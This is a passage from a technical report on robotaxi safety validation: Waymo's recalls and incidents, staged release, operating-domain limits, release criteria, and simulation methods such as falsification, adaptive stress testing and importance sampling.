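Zoox reported a related weakness in its own cars in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. A stopped or very slow car could, in rare cases, stop detecting a person lying right beside it and then move off. Zoox noted that a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. That system could protect a person the car had knocked down, if staff responded before the car moved, but not someone who had fallen next to the car without being hit.

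A simple interlock could deal with the Cruise case by holding the brakes after any impact until a person has looked at the camera images or reached the car. It would not need to classify the crash correctly, but it would leave cars blocking lanes after minor bumps.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across San Francisco. Some Waymo cars stopped before junctions and others stopped in the middle of them. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire engine from reaching an active fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m.

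Waymo designed its cars to treat junctions with dark traffic signals as four-way stops. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The confirmations had worked in smaller power cuts, when few cars needed an answer at once.

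At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Seven thousand crossings in six hours is about 19 a minute. Even if every crossing had needed an answer, 70 people could have kept up if each answer took no more than three and a half minutes. The average load probably doesn't explain the backlog. Requests may have come in bursts, taken a long time to answer or failed to get through.

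CBS News attributes the stoppage to lost 5G connections, which Waymo's account doesn't mention. Soon after the event, Smith suggested that the cars may also have rejected the advice they received, or that the system for sorting and assigning requests may have been inadequate. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, so answering one car's request might not have freed it.

The number of stalled cars is disputed. CBS News gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in junctions. Local News Matters puts the number of inoperable cars above 1,500, which is hard to reconcile with the Bay Area fleet of just over 800 that Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Waymo's lawyer declined to give state regulators a figure, calling it a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026).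 Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

The emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo by phone. Dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and in one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

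Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should reduce requests to remote staff, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. Waymo hasn't published how often remote staff used to tell a car to wait. That figure would help show how useful the check was.

Waymo's cars have since become stuck for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of them, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). The mayor then asked California for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service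 again after several cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants federal rules to require backup remote operations. More staff would help with a surge in requests, but not if an earthquake also took down the phone network.

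The cars need a fallback that works without a connection. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without mobile service. Engineers could make a car clear the junction, where traffic allows, before it sends its request from the kerb. They would need an exception for a car that has just hit something, which should stay where it is.

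## How do staged release and operating limits contain a learned driver?

A robotaxi company can limit the harm a learned driver does, before any fallback has to act, by releasing new software in stages and restricting the roads, weather and hours in which its cars drive. Neither measure requires anyone to understand the network. Both give a hidden fault fewer chances to do harm without removing it. At Waymo in 2025 and 2026, a gradual release did not reveal that cars would drive past stopped school buses, and operating limits did not keep cars out of closed freeway lanes.

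### From shadow mode to paying passengers

The first step is shadow mode, in which a person drives while the new software only logs what it would do. Engineers then compare its choices with the driver's. Among carmakers, Tesla is the best known for shadow mode, because it can run software this way in customers' cars.

Shadow mode adds almost no risk and can cover many miles. It is a good test of perception. If the human driver brakes for a cyclist and the software has detected no object there, engineers have found a perception error. They can also count how often the software would have braked unnecessarily.

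But in shadow mode the software's choices don't affect the car or the traffic around it. Suppose a car 2 m wide is in the middle of a 3.7 m lane, and the software's steering would make it drift left by 10 cm every second. The human keeps the car centred, so the software starts from the middle again each second, and the log shows a harmless error of 10 cm. If the software were driving, the car would reach the lane line after 8.5 seconds unless the software corrected the drift. The log can't show whether it would, because the car was never off-centre. It also can't show whether a van would have braked if the software had pulled out in front of it.

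The next step is to let the software drive with a trained person at the wheel. Its choices now affect the car and the traffic, but the person's interventions cut short the events that engineers most need to see. According to Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), the company's drivers may take over for safety, to obey traffic law or out of consideration for the community, and are more likely to do so in unusual traffic. During supervised testing, the software therefore probably does the least unaided driving in places such as roadworks and accident scenes.

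After that, the company removes the human driver. Waymo did this on Phoenix freeways in 2024, first with employees as passengers and later with paying customers, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that employees, journalists and other guests had been riding on freeways for more than a year before the wider public launch. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) dates that launch to 12 November 2025. Waymo first offered freeway trips to customers who had opted in to new features, and it planned to widen access gradually.

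Employee rides show that the car can finish a trip without a human to take over. Employees are also more likely than customers to report odd behaviour. But a small number of trips is unlikely to include rare conditions, and people in other cars face the risk whether or not they agreed to take part.

Other developers have moved through the stages at different speeds. Tesla's Robotaxi service still had human drivers in its cars when Waymo opened its freeway service, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab a year later, one day after it launched in Austin. Pony.ai had to go back a stage. California revoked its permit after one of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021,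 then let the company resume in late 2022 only with a safety driver, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

California has since written the order of the stages into its rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires 50,000 test miles at each phase for cars, first with a safety driver and then without, before a company can apply to run a commercial service. The company must also submit a safety case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Waymo's fleet drives about 2 million miles a week. At that rate the fleet would cover 50,000 miles in a little over four hours. The requirement can keep an unprepared company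 off the road, but it has little chance of revealing a fault that appears once in a million miles.

### Keeping the car inside its domain

California's definition of a car's operational design domain (ODD) covers the area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day in which the car is designed to drive.

Within its map boundary, Waymo's approved ODD in California covers every type of road, every speed limit, every hour, and all rain and fog. The only other exclusion for driverless cars is widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo can narrow these limits for some or all of its cars at any time, for example around certain road features or in certain weather. Waymo therefore sets most of the limits that matter from day to day, and the approved document doesn't list them.

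The simplest way to enforce a limit is through maps and routing. If freeways are off limits, the software never plans a trip that uses one. This relies on the car's location, so the car doesn't have to recognise a freeway. The same method works for anything the company knows beforehand, such as district boundaries, school hours, planned closures and forecast storms.

A map won't show cones that a road crew set out ten minutes ago. The car itself has to detect them, recognise that the lane is outside its ODD and reach a minimal risk condition. Waymo says it designed its cars to do this. But the learned driver does the detecting and recognising, so an ODD limit enforced this way partly relies on the system it is supposed to contain.

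False alarms are dangerous too. In the Pony.ai crash, a diagnostic function apparently flagged a tiny rounding difference as an error in the car's location. The driving system shut itself off, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. A location check therefore needs a fallback that can still drive the car if the main system shuts off.

California's new rules let local emergency officials declare a no-go zone, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. This could keep robotaxis away from a fire they hadn't recognised, provided the cars still have a phone connection.

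### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Waymo reviews each new software release against twelve criteria before putting it on the road. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), whose authors all work for Waymo, describes these criteria. The last column of this table shows the kind of evidence each criterion mainly uses.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Main evidence |
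|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | Engineering analysis and judgement |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible and how harmful an attack would be | Judgement |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement passes its checks | Testing |
| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver | Testing |
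| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers | Statistics |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars | Statistics |
| Rules of the road | Scores on sets of scenarios, and rates of violations | Testing and statistics |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Judgement |
| High severity | Foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury | Testing and judgement |
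| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug | Judgement |
| Risk management | Remaining risks, graded by likelihood and severity | Judgement |
| Field safety | New problems that appear in service | Monitoring and judgement |

None of the criteria requires a mathematical proof about the learned driver. The collision-avoidance tests compare the learned driver with a model of an unimpaired person who is watching the road, which is a stricter standard than an average driver.

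Each criterion has an owner, who writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation, but Favarò and colleagues do not publish them. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release before. Waymo combines the results by judgement because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet reduce such different risks to one number.

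This lets experts consider problems that no threshold anticipated. But outsiders can't tell how close a release came to failing, or whether a low collision rate made up for poor results on traffic rules. Separate people prepare the safety case and run the tests, and an additional reviewer looks for bias, but they all work for Waymo. Favarò and colleagues state that the criteria are not sufficient without the company's other processes.

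The Safety Board also decides how to release the software. It can leave a difficult condition such as dense fog out of the ODD, cap the fleet's mileage, divide the miles among cities, and install the release on a few cars at a time. Suppose a release has a fault that causes one dangerous event per million miles, in a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week. If every car ran the release, the fault would cause two events a week on average. If 5% of the cars ran it, the average would be 0.1, so there is about a 90% chance that the first week would pass without an event. The gradual rollout cuts expected early harm by 95%, but because the release drives so few miles, a first week without an event is weak evidence that it is sound.

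### What standards and regulators require

The twelve criteria form the branches of Waymo's safety case, the kind of argument that UL 4600 describes. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, explain that ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic failures, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but have an incomplete specification or insufficient ability. If a car's sensors work but it doesn't understand a ramp-closure sign, the problem falls under ISO 21448. Waymo's collision-avoidance and high-severity tests are mostly meant to find problems of that kind. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI components in road vehicles.

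In Europe, a manufacturer needs approval before it can put an automated car on the market. UN Regulation No. 157 applies to Level 3 systems and EU Regulation 2022/1426 to Level 4. Under both, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Nolte and colleagues point out that neither regulation defines risk itself. Both allow some remaining risk, as do Waymo's criteria.

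The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve new vehicle systems in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards. California's permits provide some of the advance approval that the federal system lacks.

Until April 2026, however, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. When Cruise cars blocked streets and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary halving of Cruise's fleet. Less than two months later, a Cruise car dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco. Halving a fleet should roughly halve the number of such crashes, but it doesn't make each one less severe. The new rules let the department restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions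 without revoking its permit.

### School buses

The school-bus fault began with a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software could now treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and make it drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

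Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September, and the first event Waymo knows of came on 22 September, so the gradual rollout did not reveal the problem early. Monitoring in service later found it, and engineers traced it in October and updated the cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. Atlanta's schools counted six cases from May onwards, and any that happened before 20 August must have had another cause.

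Austin's school district reported 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses, including one in which a student was still crossing the road. It asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). This limit would have prevented violations during those hours whatever their cause, but it would also have suspended service for about eight hours a day. Waymo declined because it believed its software fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the cars were now better than human drivers in this area.

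The district then issued a 20th citation for an incident that happened after the repair, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, and a violation is cited only if somebody notices it.

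### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down but kept going. Engadget reports that the flood swept the car away.

Waymo changed its operating limits that day, without waiting for new software. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall, which covers 3,791 vehicles.

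Narrowing the limits was quick, but it meant relying on a forecast of where water would collect instead of a decision by the car. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Every affected car had already received the new limits. NHTSA said in its reply to the recall filing that Waymo still had to submit a description of the final remedy. The approved ODD that Waymo submitted in California that August still included all rain.

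### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway problem also began in April 2026. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to help the cars better recognize closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo found that the software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a car that drove through a construction zone that month, told CBS News that it sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, started updating the software on 16 June and began to return to freeways on 25 June. Its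 remedy used both ways of enforcing a limit. Waymo improved its information about planned closures and focused on the cars' own ability to recognise a construction zone and slow down. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

The problem returned in the autumn:

- 1 October to 6 November: Waymo's cars are involved in eight closed-lane incidents, according to an account of recall filing 26E086 in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.
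- 5 November: Three cars drive into a construction zone, an incident dated in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. It happened on US Route 101 near Burlingame.
- 6 November: A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo narrows its freeway limits.
- 9 November: Three more closed-lane incidents occur.
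- 11 November: The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, one day before the first anniversary of the public launch.
- 17 November: The DMV announces the ban. Waymo says it is suspending freeway service in other states too.
- 19 November: Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles.

The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It added that the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving.

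The filings describe 13 entries into closed freeway lanes in April and May and 11 incidents in the autumn, after the remedy. They don't give freeway mileage for the two periods, so the rate may have fallen, but cars were still getting in, which is what matters to a road worker behind the cones. The April and November restrictions left some freeway driving open, and cars entered closed lanes again after each. Waymo's interim measure for the recall, while it works on a permanent remedy, is a complete halt to freeway driving, which keeps its cars out of closed freeway lanes.

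The second recall, 26E087, concerns cars that move off after losing sight of an officer who has told them to stop. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped when a police officer directing traffic gave it a hand signal. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Map restrictions can't exclude this danger because an officer can start directing traffic at any junction, so the car itself has to retain the instruction after it loses sight of the officer.

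California will review the freeway ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo plans to continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. If the specialists take over whenever a car approaches a row of cones, the tests will produce little of that evidence. Waymo could instead set up closures on a test track, where a specialist can safely let the car make a mistake.

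## What can simulated tests and searches for failures show?

In a simulator, learned driving software can make mistakes that would be dangerous on a road and slow to stage on a test track. Developers use simulators to run thousands of prepared situations, to search for failures automatically, and to estimate how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic. A failed test gives engineers a specific fault to examine, in either the driving software or the simulator. If every test passes, the value of the result depends on who chose the situations and how closely the simulator matches the real world.

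### From a situation to a test case

Scenario-based testing starts with a functional scenario, which is a situation described in words, such as "a car cuts in from the next lane". Engineers then choose its parameters and give each one a range, which makes it a logical scenario. The other car might appear 10–30 m ahead at 11–20 m/s. One value from each range, say 15 m and 12 m/s, gives a concrete scenario that a simulator can run. The test also needs a pass criterion, such as a gap that never falls below 2 m.

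Testing every whole number in those two ranges takes 210 runs. If engineers add the road's friction, the height of the sun, the size of the other car and its braking, with ten values each, the total rises to 2.1 million. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, discuss this "parameter explosion" in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). Waymo picks representative cases and favours covering a wide variety of situations over testing each one in fine steps.

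Coverage is how well the chosen cases represent what the system will meet in service. The number of scenarios is a poor measure of coverage, because ten thousand versions of the same cut-in don't test what the car does when a child runs out from behind a van.

### Replayed logs and closed-loop simulation

Many scenarios start as recordings of real drives. In a simple replay, also called open-loop simulation, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the software under test does. Suppose the new software brakes a second earlier than the old software did. The driver behind would have reacted, but the recorded car keeps coming and hits the test car, so engineers learn nothing from the crash. Shadow mode has the same weakness, because other drivers don't react to the software under test there either.

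In closed-loop simulation, the other road users respond to the car. Waymo now considers replay insufficient and uses large-scale closed-loop simulation to find rare events before its cars meet them on the road. But closed-loop results depend on a model of how people drive. If the simulated drivers always give way, software that pushes into gaps will look safer than it is.

Waymo's collision-avoidance tests mostly use sensor data recorded on a test track. Engineers can change the positions or speeds of the other vehicles to turn a safe recording into an emergency. The tests don't estimate whether someone else hits the Waymo car after it swerves or stops, because that would require predicting how other drivers behave.

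### Searching for a failure

Falsification is an automated search for a case in which the system breaks a stated requirement. The search works like this for the cut-in:

1. Write the requirement as a formula over time: gap(t) ≥ 2 for every t from 0 to 10 seconds.
2. Turn it into a single number, ρ = min(gap(t) − 2), where the minimum is taken over those 10 seconds. Researchers call ρ the robustness. It is negative when the requirement fails.
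3. Run one concrete scenario and calculate ρ.
4. Choose new parameters, favouring changes that have made ρ smaller.
5. Repeat until ρ is negative or the computing time runs out.

Suppose a car with a learned braking controller is travelling at 20 m/s. The controller responds half a second after the other car cuts in, then brakes at 6 m/s² until the speeds match. If the other car appears at a distance g and keeps a steady speed that is c slower, then

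ρ = g − 2 − 0.5c − c²/12

The search algorithm doesn't know this formula and sees only the result of each run.

| Run | Gap at cut-in | Speed of other car | Smallest gap | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 m | 16 m/s | 21.7 m | 19.7 |
| 2 | 20 m | 14 m/s | 14.0 m | 12.0 |
| 3 | 15 m | 12 m/s | 5.7 m | 3.7 |
| 4 | 12 m | 11 m/s | 0.75 m | −1.25 |

If each run gave only a pass or fail, the first three would have looked the same. The falling value of ρ leads the search to the failure.

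Suppose engineers then retrain the controller so that it responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². A new search again concentrates on short gaps and slow cars, but the smallest ρ it finds there is 1.1, so it reports no failure. However, retraining has also left a blind spot, and the controller now takes three seconds to respond to any car that appears between 29 and 30 m ahead. If that car is travelling at 11 m/s, the test car hits it. At 28 m, ρ is about 19, so the results don't guide the search towards the blind spot. Purely random sampling would find a failing case about once in 160 runs, so there is good reason to use both methods.

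*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) notes that falsification can handle much larger systems than formal verification but generally can't prove that no failure exists. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, likewise concludes that stress tests and estimates of failure probability give no guarantees, because they may not cover every possible scenario.

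### The most likely failure in ACAS X

A search for the lowest ρ can produce an absurd case, such as an oncoming driver swerving into the car's lane at the last moment, which would make almost any car crash. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely path to a failure, which is usually more useful to engineers.

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) says the purpose was to make sure ACAS X was robust enough to replace TCAS, the older system on airliners. The prototypes were not neural networks, but the method needs no access to a system's internal workings, so it could test a network the same way.

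The method trains an opponent by reinforcement learning. At each step the opponent chooses a disturbance, in this case how the pilots fly when they have no advisory to follow. Its reward has three parts:

- a fixed bonus if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision
- −d if it doesn't, where d is the closest the aircraft came to each other
- log p at every earlier step, where p is the likelihood of the disturbance

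Adding the logarithms of likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. Suppose one path to a collision needs three disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1, and another needs three with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01. The logarithms sum to −6.9 for the first path and −6.0 for the second, so the opponent chooses the second. That path is more likely (0.0025 against 0.001), even though it contains the least likely single disturbance.

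Lee and colleagues found near mid-air collisions in 18 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters they searched, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Ordinary random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

The opponent was choosing the pilots' actions, so the 18% is not a collision rate. In nearly 6 million randomly generated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had near mid-air collisions in about 1.7 out of 10,000. The other 82 encounters were not shown to be safe, because Lee and colleagues say it is uncertain whether they contained no collision or the search missed one.

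In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the higher one. In one three-aircraft encounter, all three received the same climb rate and never separated vertically. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, which is evidence that the search finds real faults.

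The search's results depended on the simulator. The simulated sensors had no noise, so the search could not reveal failures caused by noisy measurements. The simulated pilots never received the early traffic alerts that real pilots get, so some of the sudden manoeuvres the search found are even less likely in practice than in the model.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the opponent when only one system failed. From 2,700 starting points, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near mid-air collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. After retraining a learned controller, developers could use the same technique to look for situations that the old network handled but the new one doesn't.

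### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo tests its software in emergencies caused by another road user, such as a driver running a red light. It ran more than 13,000 such scenarios before it began driverless ride-hailing in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Just under half involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

Waymo's software has to do at least as well as a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and watching the conflict. Researchers fitted the model's response time to data on real drivers, who react faster when a surprise develops quickly. Waymo simulates the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best result, an advantage no real driver has. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

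Waymo divides the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user. In each group, the software must have no more collisions than the model, and no more events whose estimated chance of serious injury reaches a set threshold. That threshold is 1.5% for a collision with a child on foot and 10% for one with an adult pedestrian.

Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the criteria, but not by how much. Waymo also sets the difficulty of the tests by choosing the model's response time, and it uses a stricter setting for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles.

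Comparing totals within a group can hide individual failures. If the model crashes in ten scenarios out of 100 and the software crashes in ten different ones, the software passes, although an attentive person could have avoided all ten. Kusano and colleagues argue that beating the model in every scenario isn't practical, partly because the test always credits the model with its best manoeuvre.

A change in the score can also mislead. One release had more simulated collisions with crossing pedestrians than the one before. Engineers found that the new release braked harder and earlier, while the old one had braked lightly and passed close by. They judged the new behaviour more conservative and made no further changes, since the release still met the criteria.

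The tests don't produce a crash rate. Waymo concentrates on scenarios that can separate a good response from a poor one, and needs few that are trivially easy or impossible to survive. Kusano and colleagues also don't weight the scenarios by how often they happen on the road. A crash rate calculated from these scenarios would therefore mostly reflect which ones were chosen.

### What was missing from the library

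Waymo also checked its library against road tests. Engineers simulated what would have happened if safety drivers had not taken over. They reviewed 419 simulated collisions that another road user had started and found no match in the library for 106 (25%). Of those, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways.

Kusano and colleagues take this as a sign that the library already covered most situations, and they added scenarios for the rest. But Waymo had built the library from crash records, recordings of ordinary driving and years of its own testing, and it still lacked a quarter of these events. A smaller developer's library is likely to have larger gaps. The check also covers only what happened during the road tests, so it can't measure how many rarer events the library lacks.

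These collision-avoidance tests leave out sensor failures, which Waymo assesses separately. They also would not have covered the school-bus, flooding and closed-lane faults of 2025 and 2026, because none of those began with a surprising move by another road user. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes collision-avoidance testing as one of several scenario-based programmes, and its results are used for only one of the company's twelve release criteria.

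### Making rare crashes common

Scenario tests assess the risk in a particular situation rather than the average accident rate, a distinction Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) make in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. Simulating ordinary traffic could give the average, but it would take an enormous number of runs because crashes are so rare.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reduced that number by training the surrounding traffic to be dangerous at selected moments. The other cars usually drive as people do in recorded data, but occasionally one makes a hostile move, with a probability that a neural network has learned. The network learns almost nothing from the many moments in traffic that contain no danger, so the researchers removed them from the training data.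 In one experiment, they removed 99.3% of the time steps.

Hostile traffic causes too many crashes, so the researchers correct for it by importance sampling. They multiply each crash by a weight:

W = product over all time steps of P(u | s) / q(u | s)

Here P is the probability that the other car makes move u in situation s in natural traffic, and q is the probability that it does so in the hostile version. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the crashes' weights divided by the number of runs.

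Suppose a sharp cut-in happens in 1 out of 10,000 runs with natural traffic and causes a crash 20% of the time. The true crash rate is 2 per 100,000 runs. If hostile traffic makes the cut-in happen in 1 out of 10 runs, 10,000 runs produce about 200 crashes. Weighting each crash by the ratio of the two cut-in rates, 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, gives a weighted total of 0.2 crashes in 10,000 runs, or 2 per 100,000. Natural traffic would need about 10 million runs to produce 200 crashes.

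Feng and colleagues compared how many tests each method needed for a crash rate with a margin of error of 30%.

| Test | Natural traffic | Hostile traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
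| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

A real Lincoln drove on the tracks among virtual cars that the researchers added to its view of the road. They also ran 234 million simulated tests in natural traffic for the 400 m highway, and the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. The largest speed-ups lack that direct check because 25 million tests are too many to drive on a track.

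The method is statistically unbiased, meaning that on average it gives the same crash rate as the simulated natural traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the true crash rate in the example is twice the estimate, and extra runs won't reveal the error. The correction also fails if the hostile traffic never makes some move that causes crashes in natural traffic, because it can only weight crashes that occur in the simulation. Feng and colleagues mainly varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road. They left weather for later work, so the estimates don't cover crashes in fog.

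### Does the simulator match the road?

Waymo reruns about 70 of its scenarios on a test track each time it prepares to start driverless service in a new area or setting. The car drives itself, with a specialist at the wheel, towards soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo then compares the results with simulations of the same software. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs.

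Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator errs on the side of too many collisions. This is useful evidence, and developers rarely publish anything like it, but it has weaknesses:

- Waymo carried out the comparison itself and gives no collision counts.
- Seventy scenarios are about 0.5% of the library, and none can include a crash with another car.
- The total can match even if the individual cases don't. Five simulated collisions and four on the track would pass even if they happened in entirely different scenarios.

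The simulator's sensor data matter at least as much as its physics. Kusano and colleagues found that results depend heavily on how realistic the sensor data are, while Waymo has been generating a growing share of its new scenarios with simulated sensors. Waymo also repeated the whole San Francisco and Phoenix evaluation with simulated light fog.

Simulated fog that looks realistic may still not be good enough for testing. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied a standard fog formula to images from the CARLA driving simulator. The formula reproduced CARLA's own fog fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in brightness on the road. But their steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's, so they abandoned the formula. The experiment shows that engineers have to compare how the network behaves in each fog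 as well as how the images look. We can't conclude from it which is closer to real fog, because both were artificial.

Waymo runs billions of miles in simulation but says nothing can substitute for miles driven without a human at the wheel. In work funded by the car-parts supplier Continental, Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce road testing for driver-assistance and automated systems and found none that could fully replace it.

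### Failures between the tested conditions

Even a perfect simulator runs only the conditions that engineers choose. In September 2026 Ghalan and colleagues reported that a steering network could perform worst in fog thinner than the fog in the test. They found this with bound propagation, a formal verification method. It takes a range of inputs, calculates the range of values each layer of the network can produce, and ends with limits that the output cannot exceed.

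They took pairs of images from the same point on the road, one clear and one foggy, and blended them:

image(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear)

The variable s represents the strength of the fog, from 0 for clear air to 1 for full strength. The method bounds how far the steering can move for all values of s at once. Ghalan and colleagues set the tolerance at an average steering error of about 0.84 degrees, which at 20 mph would move the car 67 cm to the edge of its lane in 1.85 seconds.

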